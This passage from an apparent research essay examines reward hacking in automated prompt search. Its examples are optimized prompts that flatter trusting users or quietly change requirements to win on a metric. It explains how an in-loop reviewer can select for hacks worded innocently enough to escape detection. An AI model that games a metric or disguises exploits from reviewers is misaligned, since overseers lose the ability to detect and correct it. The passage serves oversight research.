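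Repairing the metric matters even if the firm has a good sanitized prompt. To avoid processing a long prompt on every request, a developer might train its rules into the weights and then keep training the model. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only on how far they changed someone's beliefs became substantially more misaligned, because the reward didn't distinguish honest persuasion from other kinds. Combining written strategy guidance with a stronger starting model and a reward that accounted for alignment helped. If the old metric still rewards flattering trusting users, further training could bring the flattery back, and there would be no prompt text to reveal it.

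### Readable hacks that look reasonable

Singhal and colleagues are less optimistic about reading prompts. They say hacked prompts are hard to spot because the text looks reasonable. They tuned a language model to detect the hacks because these take too many forms for a program to catch easily.

Their examples are as legible as the sycophancy prompt. An instruction to write exactly 65 sentences is clear, but a reader would need to know that the original requirement was at least 50 to see the problem. In Biddulph and Carroll's prompt, the problem is that the model is to be more honest with one user than with another, and most people would object to that without further information. This difference between the hacks probably explains why the two findings differ. Comparing each prompt with its seed would expose the changed number, but it would be less helpful for spotting the compliance vocabulary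 in Wahi's field study, since standard legal terms look like an improvement.

Wahi treats readable text as an aid to inspection, but not as a substitute for testing. A reader can fairly easily spot copied examples, instructions to use outside tools and changes to the output format. But the same instruction can affect different inputs differently, so the reader can't foresee all its effects.

Reading the result reveals less about its effects when the search edits a whole harness. Biddulph and Carroll expect harness search to share the benefits of prompt search, because its results are also stored in a form that people can read. But the main effect of a line that gives an agent access to a folder may be to expose an answer key, and the reader has to check the folder to find out.

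### Keeping the reader out of the search

Training a model against a tool that detects bad behaviour can teach the model to evade the tool. One reader argued that prompt search avoids this danger because the executor follows a strategy better when the prompt describes it clearly, so there is no benefit in hiding a hack from a human who reads the final prompt.

Reading the winning prompt is no longer a reliable way to find a hack if the loop rejects prompts that describe one. Suppose a search writes 100 prompts, and 20 of them exploit the metric and outscore the other 80. Eighteen of the 20 describe the exploit, while the other two cause it through an innocent-looking phrase. If each of the 20 is equally likely to win, someone who reads only the winner has a 90% chance of finding the exploit written out. But if a reviewer inside the loop rejects every prompt that describes an exploit, 82 prompts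 remain, and the winner is always one of the two that cause the exploit without describing it.

PROCTOR's Teacher reviews each edit during the search, which could favor hacks that are worded less obviously. The same could happen if a firm removes a hack from a prompt and restarts the search from that prompt with the same metric, because the hack would still raise the score if it came back in less obvious words. It would be safer to fix the metric first and then restart from the original seed prompt.
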